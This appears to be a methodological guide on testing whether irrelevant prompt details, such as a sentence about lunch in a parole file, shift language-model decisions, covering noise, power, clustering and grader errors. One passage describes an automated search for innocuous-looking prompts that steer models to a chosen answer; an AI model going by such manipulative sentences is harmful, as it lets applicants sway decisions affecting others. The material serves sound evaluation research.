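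The same reasoning applies to scenarios. Blandfort and colleagues found that on the triage task, models were generally easier to push towards the option they already preferred, while on BBQ they were easier to push away from it. Combining all three benchmarks gave a correlation near zero, which doesn't describe any of the three. Likewise, even a careful study of 200 parole requests is little evidence of how models decide on loans.

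### The worst case and the typical case

A researcher can search for the sentence with the greatest effect instead of sampling sentences. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) did this for four models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A language model wrote 24 instructions about style, persona or ritual that appeared to have nothing to do with the questions. A filter rejected any that used words connected with the task. The researchers tested the rest, kept the best five and had the model write 24 variations on them. They repeated this three times, then tested the best instruction on questions they had not used in the search.

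One of the researchers' goals was to make a model choose the first answer to every multiple-choice question. On a set of science questions, telling OLMo-3-7B directly to do so worked 24% of the time, while the prompts found by the search worked 74% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model, those prompts worked almost every time. The prompts did contain some hints, because the researchers had told the model that wrote them to use themes of coming first. When the researchers used gibberish instead, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B on another question set fell from nearly 100% to 57%.

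Because the final questions were new, these effects are not the chance findings that come from trying 40 sentences and reporting the best. But they are still extremes, because the search considered up to 96 prompts. Suppose 96 irrelevant sentences have real effects on the parole rate that average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. About two-thirds of the sentences will change the rate by less than 3 points, but the largest effect will typically be about 7.5 points. Reporting that one as "the effect of irrelevant text" would be badly misleading.

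The prompts also tended to work only with the model and question set the researchers had used to find them. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on school mathematics problems with a prompt developed for it on those problems, but only 14% with one developed for it on medical questions. Prompts found for OLMo also did poorly with other models. But when the researchers searched on all the question sets together, they found prompts that worked fairly well across them for a given model.

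Whether the typical effect or the largest effect matters more depends on who chooses the text. A clerk who adds the time of a hearing is not trying to influence the model, so the parole board needs to know the typical effect of the details in its files. An applicant who writes a covering letter to a bank has a reason to look for the sentence that works best, and may be able to test hundreds of sentences on the same model. The bank therefore needs to know how large an effect the best sentence could have, even if the average effect is near zero.

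## Is the shift larger than chance variation?

Even with a well-matched control, a researcher may mistake chance variation between runs for an effect.

### Flips without any effect

Suppose a model approves a request with probability p. Two runs of the same prompt disagree if one is an approval and the other a refusal, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 50% when p = 0.5 and 18% when p = 0.9. Even if the model approves a request 99% of the time, its decisions differ in about 2% of such pairs. A finding that "18% of decisions changed" may therefore reflect only chance variation.

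One correction is to rerun the unchanged prompt, count how many decisions flip, and subtract that from the number that flip when the prompt is changed. Weng, Feng and Xie did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) with LLM graders that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the actions were safe under a written policy. The researchers reworded the policy in ways that three annotators agreed kept its meaning, and also ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero.

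| Grader | Flips between re-runs | Extra flips after rewording (points) | Total flips after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 7.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | 5.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash flipped about the same share of verdicts when the wording changed. But re-runs alone would account for most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips and very few of Gemini's. The flips beyond those expected from re-runs were statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

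Extra flips are still a poor measure of effect size. If the sentence about lunch lowers a prisoner's chance of parole from 90% to 70%, the two prompts will disagree in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of pairs. Subtracting the baseline's re-run rate of 18% leaves 16 points, although the true effect is 20. If the prisoner's chance starts at 50%, the prompts will disagree half the time even if the sentence guarantees a refusal. The re-run rate is also 50%, so the subtraction gives zero. The result can even be negative if the added text makes the model more consistent.

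Re-running both prompts gives a cleaner result. If the approval probabilities are p and q, subtracting the average of the two re-run flip rates from the flip rate between the prompts leaves exactly (p − q)². In the 90% and 70% example, the re-run rates are 18% and 42%, and subtracting their average of 30% leaves 4 points, or 0.2 squared. A real effect of 20 points therefore produces only 4 points of extra flips. A researcher with enough runs to make this correction could compare the two approval rates instead.

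### Why temperature zero does not help

Even at temperature zero, rounding differences can change a model's answers, much more often in some models than in others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four graders compare the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. Across graders and question sets, the flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped about 5% of the time overall, and about 40% of the time on the pairs where its verdict ever changed. Its overall ranking was much steadier, with the same chatbots at the top in all ten runs. Ayyagari ran everything on one Google cloud platform, so the differences between models may partly reflect how that platform serves each one.

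Researchers who run open-weight models themselves can use software to remove the rounding differences. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one such system, which builds on Thinking Machines' fix. Several newer commercial models do not offer temperature zero.

Even if temperature zero made answers perfectly repeatable, it would change what the researcher is measuring, as Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. When a model answers yes or no in a single token, this setting rounds every probability to 0 or 1. A fall in the chance of approval from 51% to 49% then turns certain approval into certain refusal, while a fall from 90% to 60% doesn't change the answer.

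The rounding can also shift the average. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 33% and 100% across the questions. Its average accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature but 75% at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises researchers to keep the temperature at which they want to study the model and average over several runs. If the model answers without reasoning and the developer reveals token probabilities, researchers can eliminate run-to-run noise by using those probabilities directly.

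On a deterministic server, the changed text must have caused any flip in the decision. But in a case near 50%, almost any change to the text could flip the decision, so the flip is not evidence that lunch matters.

### Counting cases instead of runs

Suppose a researcher tests the sentence about lunch on a new set of 200 parole requests, all of them close calls. With ten runs per prompt, the approval rate falls from 50% to 46%. If all 4,000 decisions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

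√(0.50 × 0.50 / 2,000 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 2,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. The fall would be 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large only about 1% of the time.

The calculation is wrong if the sentence affects some requests more than others, because ten runs on the same request are not ten separate pieces of evidence about parole requests in general. The researcher should first calculate one difference for each request, its approval rate with the sentence minus its rate without it, and then analyse those 200 differences.

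Suppose the true effects vary between requests with a standard deviation of 25 points. The differences also contain noise, because ten runs estimate each approval rate only roughly. A rate based on ten runs has a variance of at most 50² / 10 = 250 squared points, and each difference involves two such rates. Using that maximum, which is slightly cautious, the standard deviation of the differences is

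√(25² + 250 + 250) ≈ 33.5 points

and the standard error of their average is 33.5 / √200 ≈ 2.4 points. The fall is now only 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 0.6.

The right standard error depends on which requests the claim covers. If the researcher claims only that the sentence lowered the approval rate on these 200 requests, 1.6 points is about right, because the only uncertainty comes from the runs. To claim that it would also lower the rate on other requests of the same kind, the researcher needs 2.4 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the first case with a driving test that has a published list of questions, where only the answers to those questions matter. A parole board needs the larger number because it will never see the same 200 requests again.

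The increase from 1.6 to 2.4 comes from counting requests instead of runs. Pairing itself makes a study more precise, because strong and weak requests appear equally in both conditions. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A single unpaired run can show that one model beats another only if the gap is at least about 11 points. Either pairing the problems or averaging over many runs lowers the required gap to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

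### More cases or more runs

As with wordings, extra runs reduce only the run-to-run part of the error. With n cases and K runs per prompt, and the same assumptions as before, the standard error in points is

√((625 + 5,000 / K) / n)

| Requests | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 1.7 |
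| 200 | 100 | 40,000 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 0.75 |

Spreading the original 4,000 runs over 2,000 requests would give a smaller error than running the original 200 requests ten times as often. More runs on those 200 requests could never bring the error below 1.8 points.

The first few repeated runs are still useful when new cases are scarce. In this example, run-to-run noise exceeds the real variation between requests until each prompt has eight runs. Wang found that this noise was usually the larger source of variation in comparisons between models too. A researcher who wants to know which prisoners the sentence affects also needs repeated runs, because one run per prompt reveals almost nothing about an individual case.

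Cases can be related to each other. If a researcher writes 40 prisoner histories and makes five versions of each, the sentence may affect all five versions in the same way. In the extreme, the study contains 40 independent cases instead of 200, and the true standard error is √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large as it seems. Miller measured this effect in real tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages.

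Statisticians call such groups clusters. A common way to account for them is the bootstrap. A computer draws whole clusters at random from the data, allowing repeats, until it has as many clusters as the original data. It keeps every case and run in each cluster, recalculates the shift, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated shifts estimates the standard error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

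The same paper uses a simple check that would catch many such mistakes. It compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model, so there is no effect to find. A parole researcher could split the baseline runs in half, label one half "altered" and apply the full analysis. If this test shows significant shifts much more than 5% of the time, the analysis is flawed.

### Measuring effects on individual cases

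Large shifts in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero, as Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found when they put meaningless text before test questions. They also show how to distinguish those shifts from chance variation.

Zhang and colleagues built a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, filtering out English words, and assembled ten passages of about 10,000 tokens each. They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond (science) and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many fields) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They ran every question 20 times on its own and 20 times after a passage, twice for each of the ten. They tested eight models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

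For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the passages minus its accuracy without them. The researchers defined two measures over the N questions in a set:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) Σ Δᵢ, summed over the m questions with the lowest Δᵢ

where m is a tenth of N. Instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of questions.

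Both measures are positive even if the passages do nothing. A model that has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will rarely get exactly the same number right in two sets of 20 runs. The difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 15.8 points, and its average size is

√(2/π) × 15.8 ≈ 12.6 points

An analyst who made no correction would report an instability of 12.6 points for text that had no effect at all.

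Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor with another bootstrap. For each question, they drew fake baseline and fake altered answers from the same 20 real baseline answers, so any difference between the two sets was due to chance. They calculated both measures on these fake answers, repeated the process 1,000 times, and averaged the results. They then subtracted the averages from the real measurements.

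For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 6.7 points and the noise floor 2.1, leaving 4.6. The floor was far below 12.6 because the model answered most questions almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly. The worst-tail degradation was 36.8 points before correction and 26.2 after subtracting a floor of 10.6. The results for all eight models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points, were:

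| Model | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation | Worst tail, split-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 26.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
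| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Instability alone does not show whether a model's accuracy mostly rises or falls. On GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability in the study, 13.6 points, but its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Low instability can also be misleading. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 point, but it answered just 3.8% of those questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall much.

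### Choosing the worst cases fairly

The last column of the table addresses a problem that arises whenever a researcher picks out the cases with the largest effects. If 200 parole requests each have a 50% chance of approval, each prompt is run 20 times, and the sentence being tested has no effect, the 20 requests whose approval rates fell most will still show an average fall of about 28 points. This happens because the researcher selected the requests whose rates fell most by chance. Fresh runs of the same 20 requests would show no fall on average.

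The remedy is to use half of the runs to choose the cases and the other half to measure the effect. Zhang and colleagues did this, swapped the halves, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the worst-tail degradation was 29.0 points (95% confidence interval 19.9 to 38.1).

This estimate is higher than the one from subtracting the noise floor, as it was for every model in the table. The floor is how much luck would add if there were no real effects. When real effects are large, they largely determine which questions land in the worst tenth, so luck adds less and subtracting the whole floor removes too much. The split-sample estimate is probably too low as well, because a ranking based on half the runs will miss some of the questions that the text harms most.

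The researchers found no correlation between models' changes on MMLU-Pro, but noisy measurements can hide a real correlation. They therefore compared each model with itself, using separate halves of the runs, and found an average correlation of 0.73. With measurements this reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Weng and colleagues also found little overlap between the cases on which different graders flipped. A bank therefore cannot learn which applications are at risk by testing a different model.

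Even ten tokens of nonsense, about as long as the sentence about lunch, caused measurable instability on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text lengthened to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also affected which questions the models did worse on. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 and 100 tokens on each question had a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation between the effects of 10 and 10,000 tokens was only 0.08.

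Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to a low setting sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation any further. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so the researchers told it to work step by step. With that prompt, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

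Cases where a model is close to undecided are a good place to look for an effect, but testing only those to save money would miss many of the worst failures. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often eleven leading models changed an answer when a user pushed back, using about 760,000 runs with matched controls. Effects were several times larger in these close cases, but about half of the most affected questions were ones on which the model had been certain.

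### What size of shift a study can detect

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest effect a study can detect with that probability is called its minimum detectable effect. It is about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 for 80% power.

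With a standard error of 2.4 points, the parole study could reliably detect only shifts of about 6.6 points or more. If the true shift was 4 points, the study's power was about 39%, so it would probably have missed the effect. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore little evidence that the sentence has no effect.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In this study, a measured shift must be at least 4.6 points to be significant. If the true shift is 4 points, every significant estimate in the right direction will be too large.

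Miller gives a formula for the number of cases a study needs. Written for two prompts with K runs each, it is

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ₀² / K + σ₁² / K) / δ²

where δ is the shift the researcher wants to detect, ω² is the variance of the true effects between cases, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the average run-to-run variances for the baseline and altered prompts. For a shift of 4 points, with the same figures as before, a researcher needs about 550 requests with ten runs per prompt, or about 2,800 with one. A small pilot can supply the variances, provided it includes several runs per case.

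### Testing one run per case

When a researcher has only one run per prompt for each case, McNemar's test compares the flips in each direction. If the added sentence has no effect, flips from approval to refusal should be about as common as flips from refusal to approval, however noisy the model is. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

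For example, suppose 60 of 200 decisions change, 40 of them to refusals and 20 to approvals. The statistic is 19² / 60 ≈ 6.0, which would be exceeded by chance only about 1.4% of the time. If the same 60 changes had split 31 to 29, the statistic would be close to zero and would not be evidence of a shift.

In an extreme case from Weng and colleagues' study, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 123 of GPT-5.4-mini's 200 verdicts, 122 of them from unsafe to safe. Random flips between repeated runs would not be so one-sided.

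McNemar's test cannot detect the effect of an irrelevant detail that harms some prisoners and helps equally many others, because the flips in each direction cancel out. It also assumes that the pairs of decisions are independent of one another, so applying it to all 2,000 pairs from ten runs on 200 requests would repeat the mistake of counting runs as separate cases.

### Correcting for many comparisons

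Testing many sentences or models will turn up some significant results by chance, so researchers use stricter thresholds. Holm's method keeps the probability of even one false finding at 5% or less. For 20 tests, the smallest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme) must be at most 0.05 / 20. The next must be at most 0.05 / 19, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the significant ones at 5%. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k / 20 and treats every result up to the last one that passes as significant.

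The choice can change the conclusion. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether different prompting methods made graders agree more often with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. With 400 pairs of answers, the study could detect gains of about 4 to 5 points. Of 20 comparisons, five had p-values below 0.05:

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
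|---|---|---|
| below 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| below 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0009 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.004 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.011 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Soumik used Holm's method, and three of the five results remained significant. All five would have passed the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds. Holm's method suits a claim that a particular sentence sways a particular model, where one false finding would matter. For a first search through many sentences, Benjamini-Hochberg is suitable if the researcher will test the promising ones again on new cases.

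Both methods depend on counting every test that was run. A researcher who tries 40 sentences but corrects for only the five most promising has made too small a correction. The software library *evalci* (2026) guards against this when comparing models by running every pairwise comparison and correcting for all of them.

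## Could the scoring create the effect?

Statistical tests need a list of decisions, but a model produces text, so a researcher first has to label each answer "granted" or "denied". If an irrelevant detail changes how the model words its answers, the labeling can shift the share marked "granted" even though the decisions are the same.

Suppose the prompt in the parole study asks for a final line reading "Decision: GRANT" or "Decision: DENY", and a program counts the GRANT lines. With the baseline prompts, the model grants 84 of the 200 requests and always uses the right format. With the sentence about lunch, it grants the same 84 requests, but its tone becomes more casual and ten of those answers end with "I would let him out". The program finds no GRANT line in those ten and records them as denials, so the parole rate appears to fall from 42% to 37%.

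### Turning text into decisions

A program of this kind searches for a fixed pattern, which for multiple-choice tests is often the words "answer is" followed by a letter. In *ABCD* (2026), this pattern worked on over 95% of the outputs from most models, and the failures came mainly from formatting, such as missing spaces. A failure rate of a few per cent does little harm if it is the same for both prompts, but if it rises only with the altered prompt, it can be as large as the shift under study.

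Another method compares the probabilities the model gives each option letter as its first token and records the more likely letter as its choice. This always yields a valid answer, but sometimes not the one the model would have given. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. A model about to write "I believe the answer is A" gives most of the probability to "I", so the letters are compared using only the small probability that remains. A model about to write "A possible answer could be C" is counted as choosing A. The method also doesn't let the model reason before answering.

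The third method is to have a grader read the whole answer and report the decision. Some studies combine methods. *Promptception* (2025) first searches each answer for a pattern, then passes any answer without a match to GPT-4o mini, and marks the answer as incorrect if neither step finds a choice.

### How much of the sensitivity was in the scoring?

The best-known evidence that trivial changes affect language models comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied the capitalization, spacing and punctuation around the parts of a prompt without changing its meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

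That figure is an extreme. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the valid options. When they required the output to begin with the exact answer, the median rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Under this stricter method, adding colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on one task from 33% to 61%.

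Much of the extra variation came from outputs that matched none of the options. For Falcon-7B, accuracy correlated at about 0.93 with the share of outputs that matched any option, right or wrong. With some formats, the model mostly failed to answer in the required form, and the scoring counted those outputs as wrong answers.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the reported sensitivity would remain with better scoring. They tested seven models on six question sets, with 12 differently worded templates for each set. Four were small open-weight models, including Gemma-2-9B, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers scored the answers by conventional methods where they could, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each answer with the correct one.

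On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the conventional method, which compares the probabilities of the options. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points with the grader. The grader also made the order of the four open-weight models much more stable. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, rose from about 0.30 to 0.92.

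Such a gap can arise with one template, which instructed the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that followed this instruction would begin with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point would reveal little about its choice.

A grader isn't always necessary. For mathematics problems, the conventional method used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as stable as with the grader. Switching to the grader also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the stability wasn't simply due to using newer models.

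To check the grader, Hua and colleagues had three students who did not know the study's purpose mark 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the grader's agreement with the students' majority verdict was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 for questions about long stories.

The students' marks also show that some sensitivity remained. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, 52% of questions received the same mark under all 12 templates. A small effect from each template could produce a similar figure. If each one independently had a 5% chance of changing the result, 46% of questions would show at least one change. But average accuracy can stay steady while the results for individual questions change, as it did when Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text.

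The study is therefore a good reason to distrust large effects measured with crude scoring. But it is weak evidence about details such as the sentence about lunch, because its templates reworded the instructions without adding details to the case.

### Missing answers

Some answers contain no decision because the model refuses to answer, runs out of space or produces something unreadable. Discarding these answers causes selective dropout if the irrelevant detail affects which ones lack a decision. Glöckner's simulated judge produced a decline in a similar way, by putting off long cases.

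Suppose 40 of the 200 parole requests involve violent crimes. With the baseline prompts, the model grants 4 of them and denies 36. When the prompts include the sentence about lunch, it declines to answer any of the 40 and decides the other 160 as before.

| | Baseline prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 84 | 80 |
| Denied | 116 | 80 |
| No answer | 0 | 40 |
| Parole rate among answers | 42% | 50% |
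| Parole rate if every missing answer is a denial | 42% | 40% |
| Parole rate if every missing answer is a grant | 42% | 60% |

A researcher who discards the missing answers will report that mentioning lunch makes the model 8 points more lenient, even though the mention changed no denials into grants.

The last two rows give bounds. Whatever the model would have decided in the missing cases, the shift lies between −2 and +18 points. In general, with n runs per condition, g₀ and g₁ grants and m₀ and m₁ missing answers for the baseline and altered prompts, the limits are

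lowest shift = (g₁ − g₀ − m₀) / n

highest shift = (g₁ + m₁ − g₀) / n

The upper and lower limits differ by (m₀ + m₁) / n, the sum of the two missing shares. Detecting a small effect therefore requires nearly complete data. For example, if grants fall from 42% to 37% of all runs, missing answers in 5% of the altered runs are enough to bring the upper limit to zero. The limits also leave out chance variation, so a full analysis would put a confidence interval around each one.

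Comparing only the requests that received an answer under both prompts would fix this example. Among those 160 requests, the model grants 80 under each prompt. But this leaves out the 40 violent cases, and it can fail when a model answers some runs of a request and not others. Suppose a request has a 50% chance of parole, and the altered prompt makes the model decline to answer in half of the runs that would have ended in a denial. Then 100 runs will give 50 grants, 25 denials and 25 missing answers, which raises the parole rate among the answers from 50% to 67%. Asking again until the model gives a valid answer produces the same 67%.

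Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real data in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small open-weight models about people with mental health conditions, described as American or North Korean, in situations such as renting a room. Two models always answered. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, declined 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, it declined 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Bias studies often remove refusals before scoring, which would have removed this difference.

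Even counting the responses was error-prone. The filter searched for phrases such as "I can't", but its first version recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed 20 responses with curly ones, all about North Koreans. In the second set of prompts, this error reduced the ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

Putting the refusals back into the bias scores did not reveal the difference. Two of the four graders flagged most responses as biased, whether or not they were refusals. The other two usually rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look less biased. One list of offensive words seemed to detect the difference only because it included "can", which the software found in every "I can't".

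Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate as a result in its own right. A parole study can do the same by counting grants, denials and missing answers separately for each prompt. If the board's software would treat a missing answer as a denial, the researcher should also report the rate with missing answers counted that way, because that is the rate prisoners would experience.

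Keyword searches can also overcount refusals. In *UAQFact* (2025), a keyword search counted 47.3% of one Mistral model's answers as refusals, while people reading the same answers counted 41.2%. For a Qwen model, the two rates were identical.

### Errors by the grader

Graders can also leave answers unscored. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), they failed to label 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) had models compare pieces of code. One small Qwen model specialised for code gave its verdict in the required format about 99% of the time, while a general-purpose Qwen model did so only about 44% of the time. When a verdict is unreadable, the software may fill the gap without warning. In a benchmark studied in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the software recorded "no preference".

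What a grader's mistakes do to the result depends on whether they are equally common in both conditions. Suppose it mistakes a share a of grants for denials and a share b of denials for grants. If the true parole rate is p, the measured rate is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If the error rates a and b are the same in both conditions, the measured shift is the true shift multiplied by (1 − a − b). When both rates are 5%, a true fall of 5 points is measured as 4.5. Such errors make an effect look smaller but cannot create one. But if the sentence about lunch makes grants harder to recognise, and a rises from 5% to 15%, a true parole rate of 42% is measured as 0.42 × 10 = 4.2 points lower even though the decisions haven't changed.

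A model can give the same material different scores when it grades it more than once. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models each grade the same material three times with the same settings. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of comparisons between two chatbot conversations. On a separate task, taking the majority verdict of three runs improved its agreement with people from 79.4% to 80.6%, while switching off sampling did not improve it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three scores for the same output were identical in 68.6% of cases.

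Average scores are steadier. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, repeated its grading ten times and found that the average scores varied little. Even so, they varied by about as much as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

**Wording of the instructions.** *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 graders the same items under two wordings of the same instruction and subtracted the disagreement from repeating one wording. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points when the graders rated summaries from 1 to 5, and by 3.4 to 5.7 points on three tasks with only two possible answers. Collapsing the five ratings into "high" and "low" cut the 18.1 points to 7.4, so much of the instability came from the number of categories. The graders included models from Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers, but none from OpenAI.

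The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of this study, which had several faults, including a scoring mistake. One instruction asked whether a text contained errors and another asked whether it was accurate, so "yes" had opposite meanings. The scoring treated graders that answered both correctly as inconsistent. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every model, which suggested a fault in the test.

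Changing the scoring guide can also change the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that listing the scores from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the question set. They set the temperature to zero but don't report how often scores changed when the same prompt was run again, so some of the changes may be noise.

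A grader might itself react to the irrelevant detail whose effect it is supposed to measure. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that decide whether a user's request is safe. Some requests contained recent slang, and explaining it improved the graders' performance. Adding an explanation that belonged to a different request made no notable difference overall, though some individual verdicts changed.

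This is reassuring, but the graders may be stable partly because they ignore instructions. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe", the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts on one set of requests, when they should have changed more than 15%. They followed the new definitions much better when the categories were called 1 and 2. Other graders are easier to distract. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, distracting text in the prompt lowered a GPT-based grader's accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

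Most of these graders had to assess quality or safety, which is harder than finding the decision in an answer. The study by Hua and colleagues, in which the grader agreed closely with people, is a better guide to how well a grader can find the decision. A parole researcher should therefore ask the grader only whether the answer grants parole, denies it or does neither, not whether the answer is fair.

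### Blinding and checking by hand

Blinding means that whoever scores an answer does not know which condition produced it. The grader should see the model's answer without the prompt, and the answers should be in random order and labeled with arbitrary numbers. Graders can also be blinded to the model's identity. Kashif and colleagues originally told graders which model had written each response. When they reran three of the graders without the model's name, the difference between nationalities remained.

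An answer can still reveal its condition, for example by mentioning lunch. Sending the grader only the final paragraph reduces this risk, as long as that paragraph always contains the decision. A researcher can also test for the problem by having the grader score the same answers twice, once with the references to lunch and once without. Since the decisions are identical, any difference in scores beyond the grader's re-run rate comes from how the grader responds to those references.

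People should check a sample of the results, also without knowing the condition. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), about one in ten automated evaluations contained discrepancies. Adding more automated graders doesn't replace this check, because they can miss the same errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, all 14 graders missed 26% of the invalid outputs.

The sample has to be large enough to compare error rates between conditions. If a grader is wrong 5% of the time, checking 100 answers from each condition measures the difference in error rates to within about 6 points, which is too imprecise to show whether grading errors explain a 5-point shift. Checking 400 from each measures it to within about 3 points. It is more efficient to read every answer on which a pattern search and a grader disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample can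 catch errors that cause no disagreement. Kashif and colleagues read all 67 responses that their filter had flagged in the first set of prompts and found four that were not refusals, but reading flagged responses could not reveal the refusals that the filter missed because they contained curly apostrophes.

### Forced choices, free answers and ratings

Requiring the model to choose between two options makes scoring easy, but it can rule out the answer the model would have given. Nearly half of the rejections in the original parole study were postponements. A model that can only grant or deny parole has to pick one even when it would have postponed, and an irrelevant detail may determine which. The options should match those available to the real decision-maker, including "postpone" or "ask for more information" where these exist.

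Free answers show such responses, along with conditions and doubts, but they need more interpretation. One compromise is to let the model reason freely and then give its decision in a fixed final line, with the same instruction in both prompts. Most answers are then simple to score, and only the irregular ones need a grader or a person.

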